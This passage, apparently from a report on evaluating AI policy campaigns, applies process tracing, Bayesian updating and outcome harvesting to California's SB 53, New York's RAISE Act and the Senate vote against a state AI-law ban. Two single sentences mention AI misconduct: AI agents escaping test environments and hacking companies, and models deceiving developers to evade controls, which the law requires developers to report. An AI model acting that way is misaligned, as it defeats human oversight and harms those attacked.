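The pattern is consistent with industry having real but limited influence. CalChamber and its allies thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Some changes went against industry's interests. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, and smaller frontier developers gained a basic duty to publish information about their models.

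The table omits the audits and the penalty because the July letter responded to a version that required no audits and left the size of the penalty blank. On 16 July, the committee added a scale of penalties and audits starting in 2030. Industry's opponents lost the audits compared with the committee's version, but they lost nothing compared with the version Wiener had brought to the committee eight days earlier. An evaluator who reports that lobbying removed the audits should state which draft is the baseline.

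Billen explained the late changes differently at the hearing, saying that they addressed good-faith concerns and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. That may be true of the new duties for smaller developers, but it can't explain the removal of the audit requirement, which the committee noted had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, and the amendments made the bill's size threshold more important.

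Doubts that there were enough qualified auditors are a more plausible alternative, because commenters on the group's draft report had raised them. But the committee had already tried to address that problem by delaying the audits until 2030. Other cuts could have come from the governor's office for its own reasons, or from concern about the law's cost to the state.

It is much harder to establish which companies caused which cuts. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said a few days after the final vote that he could not recall many of the details. These statements are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it shaped the law through the governor, but also with OpenAI having made no difference to any clause.

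Not all companies wanted the same things. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but in its endorsement it asked for more detailed disclosure of safety tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The late amendments had reduced the detail and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Anthropic may have asked for other cuts in private, but an evaluator can't credit it with every change that made compliance easier.

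### Verdicts and the evidence that could change them

The documents provide good evidence that SB 1047's campaign was one of the causes of SB 53. The evidence is strongest that the veto led to the working group and that Wiener built the new bill from the group's report and from SB 1047. There is moderate evidence that the change of approach reduced resistance, and weak evidence about why Newsom signed. The evidence is too weak to show that California would still have no frontier AI law if SB 1047 had never existed.

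The most useful interviews would be with the aides who drafted the veto message and recruited the experts. If their emails showed that Newsom had planned an expert group on frontier models before SB 1047 became a serious prospect, the claim would lose much of its support. Wiener's staff could say whether they always intended to expand the January bill or did so only because of the report. Members of the working group could say how much they discussed SB 1047.

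The claim that industry opponents collectively helped narrow SB 53 is also well supported. The evidence is moderate for particular clauses, such as the exclusion of contractors and the loss of the attorney general's power, because the opponents asked for those changes and got them, but others may have asked for them too. It is weaker for the penalty and the audits, because the July letter contains no matching request. There is not enough public evidence to support any individual company's claim to have caused a particular cut.

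Marked-up drafts from July to September, with their accompanying messages, could settle much of this. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the Legislature released letters from opponents of the whistleblower provisions but withheld direct communications with Wiener's office, under an exemption that permits secrecy but does not require it. Messages in which companies supplied wording that later appeared in the bill would raise the grade for those clauses. The claim would become much weaker if the governor's staff had proposed the same cuts before hearing from any company.

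## New York: process tracing and the rewriting of the RAISE Act

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI bill the state legislature had passed in June, with the text of California's SB 53. Tech companies and investors had spent months lobbying against the bill, and critics of the rewrite blamed the lobbying. But Hochul could have had other reasons to prefer California's version. Process tracing, a method from political science, gives evaluators rules for judging how strongly each piece of evidence supports one explanation over another.

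### Four tests of evidence

Process tracing tests a causal explanation of a single case. The evaluator writes down the proposed mechanism as a chain of actions by particular people, each leading to the next, and then looks for the traces each step should have left, such as an email, a dated draft or a calendar entry. A trace supports the claim only if it is more likely to exist when the claim is true than when it is false.

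The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests of this kind in 1997. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Effect on the odds if found | Effect on the odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | × 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |
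| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | × 95 | × 0.05 |

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a lobbyist wrote a particular clause. Checking whether the lobbyist knew about the bill before the clause appeared is a hoop test. Not knowing would almost rule out the claim, but knowing gives it little support because many other people knew too. If the clause repeats a spelling mistake from the lobbyist's earlier memo, that is a smoking gun. The absence of such a mistake hardly weakens the claim, because most lobbyists who write clauses don't leave one. A straw in the wind, such as a rumour that the lobbyist was pleased with the clause, shifts the odds slightly either way. Doubly decisive evidence, which is rare, would settle the question whether or not the evaluator found it.

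The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the evidence is absent, the evaluator uses the chances of not finding it instead. If the odds start even, finding a smoking gun raises them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A thorough search that finds no smoking gun lowers the probability only to about 45%, whereas a failed hoop test lowers it to 11%.

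### From the June bill to the March amendments

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Gounardes (2025) announced its passage in the State Senate on 12 June. The governor then had until the end of the year to act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She could also negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a second one with the agreed changes.

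Hochul sent lawmakers her marked-up version of the bill, or redline, on 9 December. Sources who had read it told Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) and Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*) that its wording was nearly identical to SB 53's. After bargaining with lawmakers, she signed the June text on 19 December on the understanding that they would amend it. They introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

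| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's redline, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in the redline |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
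| Incidents that developers must report | Events that increase the risk of serious harm | Mainly harm that has already happened | Mainly harm that has already happened |
| Published safety plan | Protections, with many aspects described in detail | The developer's general approach to risks | "In detail", how the developer "handles" risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

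The June bill also covered some cheaper models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold for covering them as $5 million in computing costs. The redline removed these models from the bill, and the sponsors did not get them restored.

The table leaves out independent audits and whistleblower protections because the accounts conflict. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the March amendments removed both. According to MultiState, legislators removed both before the bill passed. If MultiState is right, an evaluator relying on Cooley would wrongly attribute both cuts to the governor. Comparing the printed versions of the bill would show which account is right.

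The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that developers would have to start registering in November 2026.

### The lobbying claim, step by step

The claim to test is that lobbying by the bill's opponents in industry was one of the causes of Hochul's decision to replace the text. What follows is an illustration from public sources, not a formal evaluation. The mechanism has four steps:

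1. The opponents want New York to adopt something closer to SB 53.
2. They press the governor's office for it before 9 December.
3. Hochul or her advisers change their plans as a result.
4. Her staff draft the redline.

The claim passes a hoop test at the first step. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging major changes to the bill and suggesting that it more closely mirror SB 53. Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, noted that a representative of the New York industry group Tech:NYC had told The New York Times much the same.

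Effort at the second step is well documented. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* used state disclosure records to examine the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, and its Google ads about the RAISE Act had appeared more than 6 million times. Two other trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul for a veto.

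Leading the Future had the most money. It is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The San Francisco Public Press reported that it had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. The group released its first attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the week of the redline.

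This spending is poor evidence that the lobbying worked. The groups committed the money before they knew the result, so they would have spent about as much even if Hochul was going to ignore them. If the chance of seeing such spending is 95% either way, then by Bayes' rule seeing it leaves the odds unchanged. The disclosures matter because their absence would have counted heavily against the claim.

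The later spending in Bores's race shows that outspending the other side does not guarantee success. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him by June 2026. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him. Despite this larger effort, he lost the primary to Micah Lasher, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). But his defeat does not show that Leading the Future's spending worked, since Lasher may have won for unrelated reasons.

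Public evidence is weakest for the third step, on which the claim depends. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The source had read the redline but was guessing at how Hochul decided. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations have no impact on government decisions, but a spokesperson would say this whether or not it was true. Hochul's staff had probably begun the redline before the first attack ad appeared, so the ad can't explain much. The threat of such ads could have influenced them earlier, since the super PAC's plans to oppose Bores were public by late November.

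The fundraising evidence is just as ambiguous. The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reported that Hochul raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. But Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser on 3 October that brought Hochul's campaign nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suggested that she had delayed her decision so that she could collect as much as possible from both sides. That might explain the delay, but not her choice of text.

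Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) during the December talks. This confirms that the campaign reached the sponsors, who were resisting the redline, but it is much weaker evidence that the campaign reached the governor.

### Why the copied text proves so little

Lobbying could explain why Hochul proposed a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and the copying looks like the most striking evidence for that claim because the companies asked for SB 53. At least three other explanations are possible. Hochul may have wanted New York's law to match California's. She may have feared that a federal rule would override or block state AI laws (preemption) and hoped a uniform approach would be easier to defend. Or she may have thought the June bill was too broad or vague.

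Several of these motives could have worked together, but the evaluator needs mutually exclusive explanations to apply Bayes' rule. The lobbying explanation therefore covers every case in which lobbying contributed, alone or with other causes. Under each rival explanation, lobbying contributed nothing and the named motive was the main one. The numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 | Probability after |
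|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying was one of the causes | 25% | 70% | 28% |
| A wish to match California | 25% | 90% | 36% |
| Fear of federal preemption | 25% | 60% | 24% |
| The governor's own caution | 25% | 30% | 12% |

A governor who wanted to match California would almost certainly copy its law. One who was merely cautious would be less likely to copy it, because editing the vaguest clauses or vetoing the bill were also options. The copied text therefore weakens the caution explanation, but it raises the probability of the lobbying claim only from 25% to 28%. An evaluator who started that probability at 50% and divided the rest equally among the other explanations would finish at 54%.

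Suppose the redline contained an unusual clause that was not in SB 53, and someone found the same wording in a private paper that a trade group had sent to the governor's office in November. The chance of finding such a match is perhaps 20% if lobbying contributed, since lobbyists often make their case in meetings rather than in writing, and 1% if it did not. Finding one would raise the probability that lobbying contributed from 28% to 89%. A complete search that found nothing would lower it only to 24%. No one has publicly reported such a match in the RAISE Act.

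### Evidence about the governor's other motives

Some evidence suggests that Hochul wanted California's law for its own sake. Gounardes said that her office insisted on importing California's approach and that the sponsors could not change its mind. Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than Tech:NYC had requested, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If lobbyists had been shaping the redline, it would probably have kept some of that wording. Its absence counts modestly against the lobbying claim, though other industry groups may have wanted the whole of SB 53. Lobbyists may also have persuaded her that the two states should match, in which case her wish to match California was part of how they influenced the bill, not an alternative explanation.

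The dates count somewhat against the preemption explanation. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after the redline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The signed order could not have caused the redline, but the threat of one could have, because Trump announced his plan that same week and Congress had been considering its own ban. If fear of preemption had been Hochul's main motive, we might expect her to stay closer to California's law once the order was in force. But eight days later, she agreed to a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties than California's. She also wrote on X that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI, though a governor worried about preemption might have said that publicly anyway.

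Her signing memo supports the caution explanation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The memo is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because a governor who had given in to lobbyists would also want to give a respectable reason.

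We can test the vagueness explanation against the changes. If vagueness was the problem, the redline should have removed vague standards, and it did remove the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. But it also cut a penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which did not make the law any clearer. That cut makes sense if the governor was adopting SB 53 as a package or wanted a milder law.

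Hochul's later decisions don't separate the explanations well either. In November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers, calling it "inflexible" and raising constitutional concerns. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against the bill and warned of constitutional problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). They may have persuaded her, or she may have agreed with them from the start. Two months earlier she had said that the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch", which suggests that she didn't always side with the industry. By then, however, several AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, so her views may have changed since the redline.

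The public evidence leaves the lobbying claim plausible but unproven. The claim that industry influenced New York's final wording is stronger, because industry opponents had already helped to narrow California's SB 53, and much of that narrower text is now law in New York, whatever Hochul's reasons for copying it.

### What the sponsors won back

Bores and Gounardes made their own contribution claim. Bores said they had moved the law "beyond SB 53", and Gounardes called it the strongest in the country, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The claim to test is that their bargaining between 9 and 19 December helped cause the provisions that went beyond the redline.

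The 72-hour deadline is good evidence that the sponsors' bargaining mattered. It was in the sponsors' bill, disappeared from the redline and returned after ten days of talks. California's SB 53 had nothing like it for ordinary incidents, so Hochul's staff could not have restored it by copying more of that law. Suppose, again for illustration, that the deadline had a 70% chance of returning if the bargaining mattered and a 10% chance if it did not. Even odds that the bargaining mattered would then become 7 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

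Hochul may have started with a harsh redline because she expected to compromise. That would have made her concessions easier to make, but someone still had to bargain for them, and it was probably not only the sponsors. Route Fifty credits legislative leaders with strengthening the text, while MultiState describes a compromise between Bores and the governor. Minutes or messages from the talks might show who insisted on what.

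The higher penalty for repeat violations is also good evidence, because Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. The requirement to describe safety measures "in detail" resembles language in the June bill, so it probably also came from the legislature's side.

The evidence is weaker for the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which Gounardes listed among the gains. The June bill had given oversight to the state's homeland security division, and SB 53 has no equivalent office. The sponsors may have proposed the new office, but it could also have been Hochul's idea, since the department is part of her administration and already supervises cybersecurity at financial firms. It is also unclear who proposed the fee that large developers must pay towards the office's costs. MultiState found no such fee in the earlier versions of the bill or in California's law.

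The sponsors won back the reporting deadline, but the amended law no longer requires many of the reports that would have come before any harm. The June bill required developers to report "safety incidents", which included events that only increased the risk of harm. The amended law requires them to report "critical safety incidents". Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, only if the theft results in death or injury. Developers must still report one kind of event before it causes harm, which is when a model deceives them to get round their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

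### Objections to the numbers

An obvious objection to Bayesian process tracing is that evaluators make the probabilities up. Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act was a single event, so the 70% and 90% in the table above aren't based on observed frequencies. Precise results can make guesses seem more reliable than they are.

Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, answers that evaluators can use verbal levels of confidence, such as "highly confident" or "barely more confident than not", each tied to a range of probabilities. They can then check whether their conclusion holds across the range. The copied text is still weak evidence if we set the probability of finding it under the lobbying explanation anywhere from 50% to 80%, because the probability of the claim then falls between 22% and 31%.

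The result for the imagined trade-group paper is more sensitive to the assumed probabilities. Staff might have borrowed one clause from a lobbyist who had no part in their earlier decision to use SB 53. If we raise the chance of that from 1% to 5%, the probability of the lobbying claim is 61% instead of 89%. The paper would be much stronger evidence that lobbying shaped the clause than that it caused the whole rewrite.

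Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, built these ideas into a method called contribution tracing, which tests contribution claims with explicit criteria for what data to collect and how much confidence the data justify. They illustrated it with an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. They argue that explicit criteria reduce confirmation bias, which seems right as long as evaluators set the criteria early. An evaluator who has already written that heavy spending is equally likely whether or not a campaign had an effect will find it hard to present the spending later as proof.

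Befani also found that people in her workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns, which helped convince her that the formal version was necessary. Someone who treated the American Innovators Network's ad budget as proof of its influence would be making this mistake.

Others think the formula isn't worth the effort. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* compares three versions of process tracing in international development and recommends a "middle path", in which evaluators use the evidence tests and scoring guides but not formal updating. Evaluators studying the RAISE Act would lose little by doing this, because most of the public evidence is too weak for exact figures to matter.

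Evaluators using the formula can multiply the effects of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent once we assume that a given explanation is true. Lapowsky, Axios and Dayen all relied on unnamed people who had seen the redline, and their sources may have overlapped. If each report alone would multiply the odds by 1.5, the three together would multiply them by about 3.4 if they were independent, but should multiply them by only 1.5 if they all repeated one person's opinion.

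Even if the 89% were well founded, it would indicate only how confident we can be that lobbying played a part, not how large its effect was. Befani and Mayne accept the same limit for their version of the method in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*.

### When the records are closed

Another objection is that the most important evidence about a political decision is usually private. New York does not publish details of negotiations over chapter amendments, and the public learned about the redline through leaks. People who leak tend to be unhappy with what they have seen, so their accounts probably overrepresent one side.

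Closed records make missing evidence much less informative. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of an incriminating lobbying paper if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false, but only one such paper in ten ever becomes public. The chance of seeing one is then 2% if the claim is true and 0.1% if it is false. Finding one would still multiply the odds by 20, but finding none would lower a 50% probability only to 49.5%. An evaluator who searched only public documents and found nothing therefore has very little evidence that lobbying had no effect. The secrecy isn't evidence that lobbying had an effect either, because New York's process is secret in both cases.

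Befani advises evaluators to decide which evidence would be most revealing before collecting any. She divides it into evidence that a supporter of the claim would "love to see", like a smoking gun, and evidence that they would "hate not to see", like a passed hoop test. She also warns that the method may require evaluators to build more trust with the people who hold sensitive documents. For the RAISE Act, the first document to request is the earliest draft of the redline, with its date and covering messages. If Hochul's staff had proposed using SB 53 before any opponent of the RAISE Act suggested it to them, the lobbying claim would lose most of its support. If the proposal first appeared in notes from a meeting with those opponents, the claim would be much stronger.

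## The US Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws

Early on 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. A day earlier, the ban had looked likely to pass. More than a hundred groups had opposed it, and several people soon claimed credit for the vote or credited their allies.

Contribution analysis begins with one campaign's theory of change, which makes it hard to apply when so many campaigns want the same thing. Outcome harvesting starts from changes that have already happened and works back to who contributed to them. Evaluators can then use the general elimination method to rule out explanations that don't fit the evidence. To illustrate, the analysis below applies both outcome harvesting and general elimination to public sources.

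### Outcome harvesting

Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012), in *Outcome Harvesting*, a guide funded by the Ford Foundation, set out six steps:

1. The evaluator and the people who will use the findings agree on the questions and the level of detail.
2. The evaluator searches documents and interviews for changes, and drafts a description of each.
3. The campaigners correct the drafts and add other outcomes, often over several rounds.
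4. People who know about an outcome but are independent of the campaigners say whether they agree with the description.
5. The evaluator sorts the outcomes and uses them to answer the questions.
6. The evaluator helps the users discuss what to do with the answers.

An outcome in this method is a change in what a person or organisation does. "Senators became more aware of AI" doesn't qualify unless they also acted differently. The description gives the actor, the change, the date and the place, and a separate statement explains the contribution. One entry for the Senate fight might read:

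- **Outcome:** On the evening of 30 June 2025 in Washington, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew from a compromise on the ban and filed an amendment to remove it.
- **Contribution:** The night before, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) produced an analysis suggesting that the compromise might not protect the state laws she cared about. Advocacy groups brought it to the attention of Senate leaders the next day.

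At step 4, informants use the guide's sample form to say separately whether they agree with the outcome and with the contribution. The contribution is much harder to judge. In one of the guide's examples, Iran released a women's rights activist from prison in 2011 after an international association coordinated groups working for her release. An informant from one of those groups could confirm that the groups held conference calls, but would have little way of knowing why Iranian officials let her go.

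The guide also lets campaigners recommend their own informants. An ally from another organisation counts as independent under the guide's definition but may still want the campaign to look good. The best informants have no stake in who gets the credit, though people on the losing side can also be useful.

Wilson-Grau and Britt warn that evaluators often fail to recognise "non-action" as an outcome. Preventing something can matter a great deal, but it is awkward to describe as a change. Blackburn's reversal in the Senate makes this easier because she visibly did one thing on Sunday and the opposite on Monday.

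### The general elimination method

In *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology*, the philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven (2008) argued that researchers can establish causes without randomised trials. He proposed that they list every plausible cause of an outcome and the chain of events each would have to involve, then compare those chains with the facts and rule out any cause whose chain is incomplete. If several causes remain, they are co-causes.

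Scriven had helped study aid to very poor farmers in East Africa. The farmers' welfare improved after the aid arrived, and the evaluators checked more than a dozen other possible causes, including good weather, higher milk prices and money sent home by relatives. Patton (2008) evaluated a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court case and interviewed 45 people, including the attorneys who had argued each side. According to BetterEvaluation, he aimed to rule out rival explanations until the most valid one remained.

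TASO's *General Elimination Methodology* describes the method as similar to process tracing but simpler, and notes that there are few published examples. In one, researchers evaluating a social marketing campaign on the island of Bonaire asked why a threatened parrot had become more common there. After ruling out other causes, they concluded that poaching and demand for pet parrots had fallen, probably because of the campaign, law enforcement and school lessons together.

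Evaluators can use the method to credit a cause even when the outcome was overdetermined, because they don't have to establish what would have happened without that cause. But they can only identify causes they thought to list, and when they can't eliminate a cause, the evidence for it is closer to a passed hoop test than to a smoking gun.

### From the House bill to the Senate floor

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz later asked the Trump administration to override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a huge budget bill that included a ten-year ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that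 she hadn't known the ban was in it.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but under its Byrd Rule the contents must mainly concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, therefore made compliance with the ban a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million in new funding for broadband and AI. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this, to the surprise of many insiders.

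Axios reported that the link to broadband then drew more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, after groups quickly warned that states could also lose their shares of an existing $42 billion broadband programme. She reopened her decision on 26 June. The revised text made clear that a state would risk its existing share only if it took some of the new money.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn, the ban's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, agreed a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a page that promoted the Democrats' effort to remove the ban, reproduced objections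 to this condition. A coalition of more than 130 organisations said that many of these laws burden AI systems by design. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices, would lose its protection from the ban.

The deal lasted about a day. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, reconstructs Monday's events. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, asked the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon for the first hour of his show, *War Room*, to attack the compromise. Bannon spoke to Blackburn later that morning. By 2 p.m. a lobbyist had heard that she would try to remove the ban. At 8 p.m. she confirmed that she was abandoning the deal, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and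 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, filed the amendment to remove the ban.

### Why the margin is misleading

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47, so the amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the ban. Blackburn's reversal made the count 50–50, and a tie would have defeated the amendment unless Vice President Vance voted for it. Susan Collins then signed on, bringing the number of supporters to 51.

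Once it was clear that the ban would lose, its supporters had little reason to be recorded voting for it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had backed the ban, said that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill. They needed that unity, since the bill passed by only 51–50, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

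Nguyen treats the 52 Republican votes as a display of the populist right's power. If Chilson is correct, most of them are not evidence of who persuaded whom. The amendment may have had a few more votes than it needed, since Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, names Ron Johnson as another Republican rebel. But an evaluator should try to explain the four or five votes that decided the outcome, especially Blackburn's.

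A defensive win also counts only if the ban would otherwise have become law. The ban probably would have passed the Senate. Republican leaders and the White House supported it, and opponents feared that the majority leader would restore it in a final amendment even if they won the first vote. The House was less certain because Greene had promised to vote against any bill that contained the ban. The House passed the final version 218–214, so her vote alone would not have defeated it, but if one other Republican had also switched, the bill would have failed on a tie.

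### Who claimed what

Some claims of credit were very broad. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups had been key. Bannon called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI". By contrast, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gave AI safety groups "a lot of credit" but described the result as more a victory for opponents of the tech industry than for AI safety.

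| Group | What it did | Source | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors and attorneys general | 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general opposed the ban | The governors' letter, quoted by Woolf | Inside Privacy confirms the opposition, but not any effect on Blackburn |
| Child-safety groups | Warned that the compromise would weaken state protections for children | Common Sense Media's statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee | Moderate: Axios reports that groups pressed this point, and Blackburn mentioned children when she withdrew |
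| Artists | Writers Guild of America East urged people to call their senators | The guild's statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee | Weak: Blackburn mentioned "creators", which fits the claim without confirming it |
| Civil society coalitions | Demand Progress organised over 140 groups against the ban; others raised the risk to broadband money | Obsolete; Winters, in The Markup | Good for the parliamentarian's second look, which Axios links to the warnings; weak for Blackburn's reversal |
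| The populist right | Bannon and Davis rallied listeners and lobbied Blackburn; Davis urged Trump's aides to stay out | Bannon and Davis, interviewed by Nguyen | Moderate: Republican staffers and tech lobbyists agreed, but Blackburn's office disputed it |
| AI safety groups | LawAI analysed the compromise; ARI, Encode and others campaigned against it | ARI's statement; Transformer | Moderate: Axios confirms that groups used the loophole argument, without naming LawAI |

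The populist right's claim has the most detailed support, but much of it comes from Bannon and Davis. Davis said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with senators' offices. He also said that he had texted Trump and urged him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Agreement from staffers and lobbyists is better evidence, since some of them had wanted the ban to pass. But they may have preferred blaming a hostile podcaster to admitting that the compromise was badly drafted.

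Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that had lobbied against the ban, told Nguyen that events had gone "basically" as Bannon and Davis described. His agreement is useful evidence because he was giving them credit that his own side could have claimed. But he wasn't neutral, and he may have relied on Bannon and Davis's account, since he sent Nguyen a link to an episode of *War Room*.

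Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal. A senator has an obvious reason to deny that a podcaster changed her mind, but the denial has some credibility because she had opposed the ban before Bannon called, and Axios (2025) described her main motives as Tennessee's AI laws and her long fight for a federal children's safety law.

Outcome harvesting also requires evaluators to look for negative outcomes, which campaigners tend not to report. The same Axios article quotes a lobbyist who thought Blackburn's break with Cruz had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz chaired the committee whose help she needed. Child-safety groups may therefore have protected state laws but made the federal law that many of them wanted less likely to pass.

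### Which explanations survive

The parliamentarian allowed the ban under the Byrd Rule, though many people had expected her to remove it, and the senators then removed it themselves. Her ruling therefore does not explain why the ban failed. We can also rule out the explanation that the industry gave up. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but American Edge, a group funded by Meta, was buying advertisements in its favour, and tech trade groups complained after the vote.

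Another possible explanation, that Trump wanted the ban gone, seems unlikely because his commerce secretary and his chief AI adviser both publicly supported it. His silence may still have mattered, since supporters of the ban hoped he would endorse it at about 1 a.m. and give nervous Republicans a reason to hold firm. But Blackburn and Collins had already changed sides by then, so his silence can't explain why they did.

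The Democrats' 47 votes were essential, but The Texas Tribune (2025) had reported several days earlier that most Democrats appeared ready to remove the ban. The governors' opposition was also well known by Sunday. These causes help explain why one senator could decide the result, but not why that senator made a deal on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday.

Blackburn's own convictions remain a possible explanation, but she already held them on Sunday, so she must have learned something new about the text, felt new pressure, or both. The LawAI analysis and the populist campaign both fall in the right period, and they would have complemented each other. The analysis gave her a reason to say the deal had failed on its own terms, and Bannon offered her political support if she left it. Davis's complaint that the compromise was "actually worse than the original" may have come from the legal criticism,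 though there is no public evidence of that.

There is good evidence that outside objections helped cause Blackburn's reversal, and moderate evidence that Bannon and Davis contributed, as did AI safety groups. The evidence isn't good enough to rank their influence. The most useful record would be the first draft of her amendment, because if her staff began it before Bannon's call, he could at most have strengthened a decision she was already making. Emails showing when her office received the LawAI analysis would similarly help establish whether it came early enough to influence her.

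### Did fears of catastrophe play any part?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, argued that opposition to the ban had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. He presumed that worries about it mattered in the background, but thought hardly anyone had voiced them.

He seems to be right about Blackburn. She accepted the compromise when she thought it protected children and artists, and none of the reasons she gave publicly concerned catastrophe. Transformer's author went further and bet that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed.

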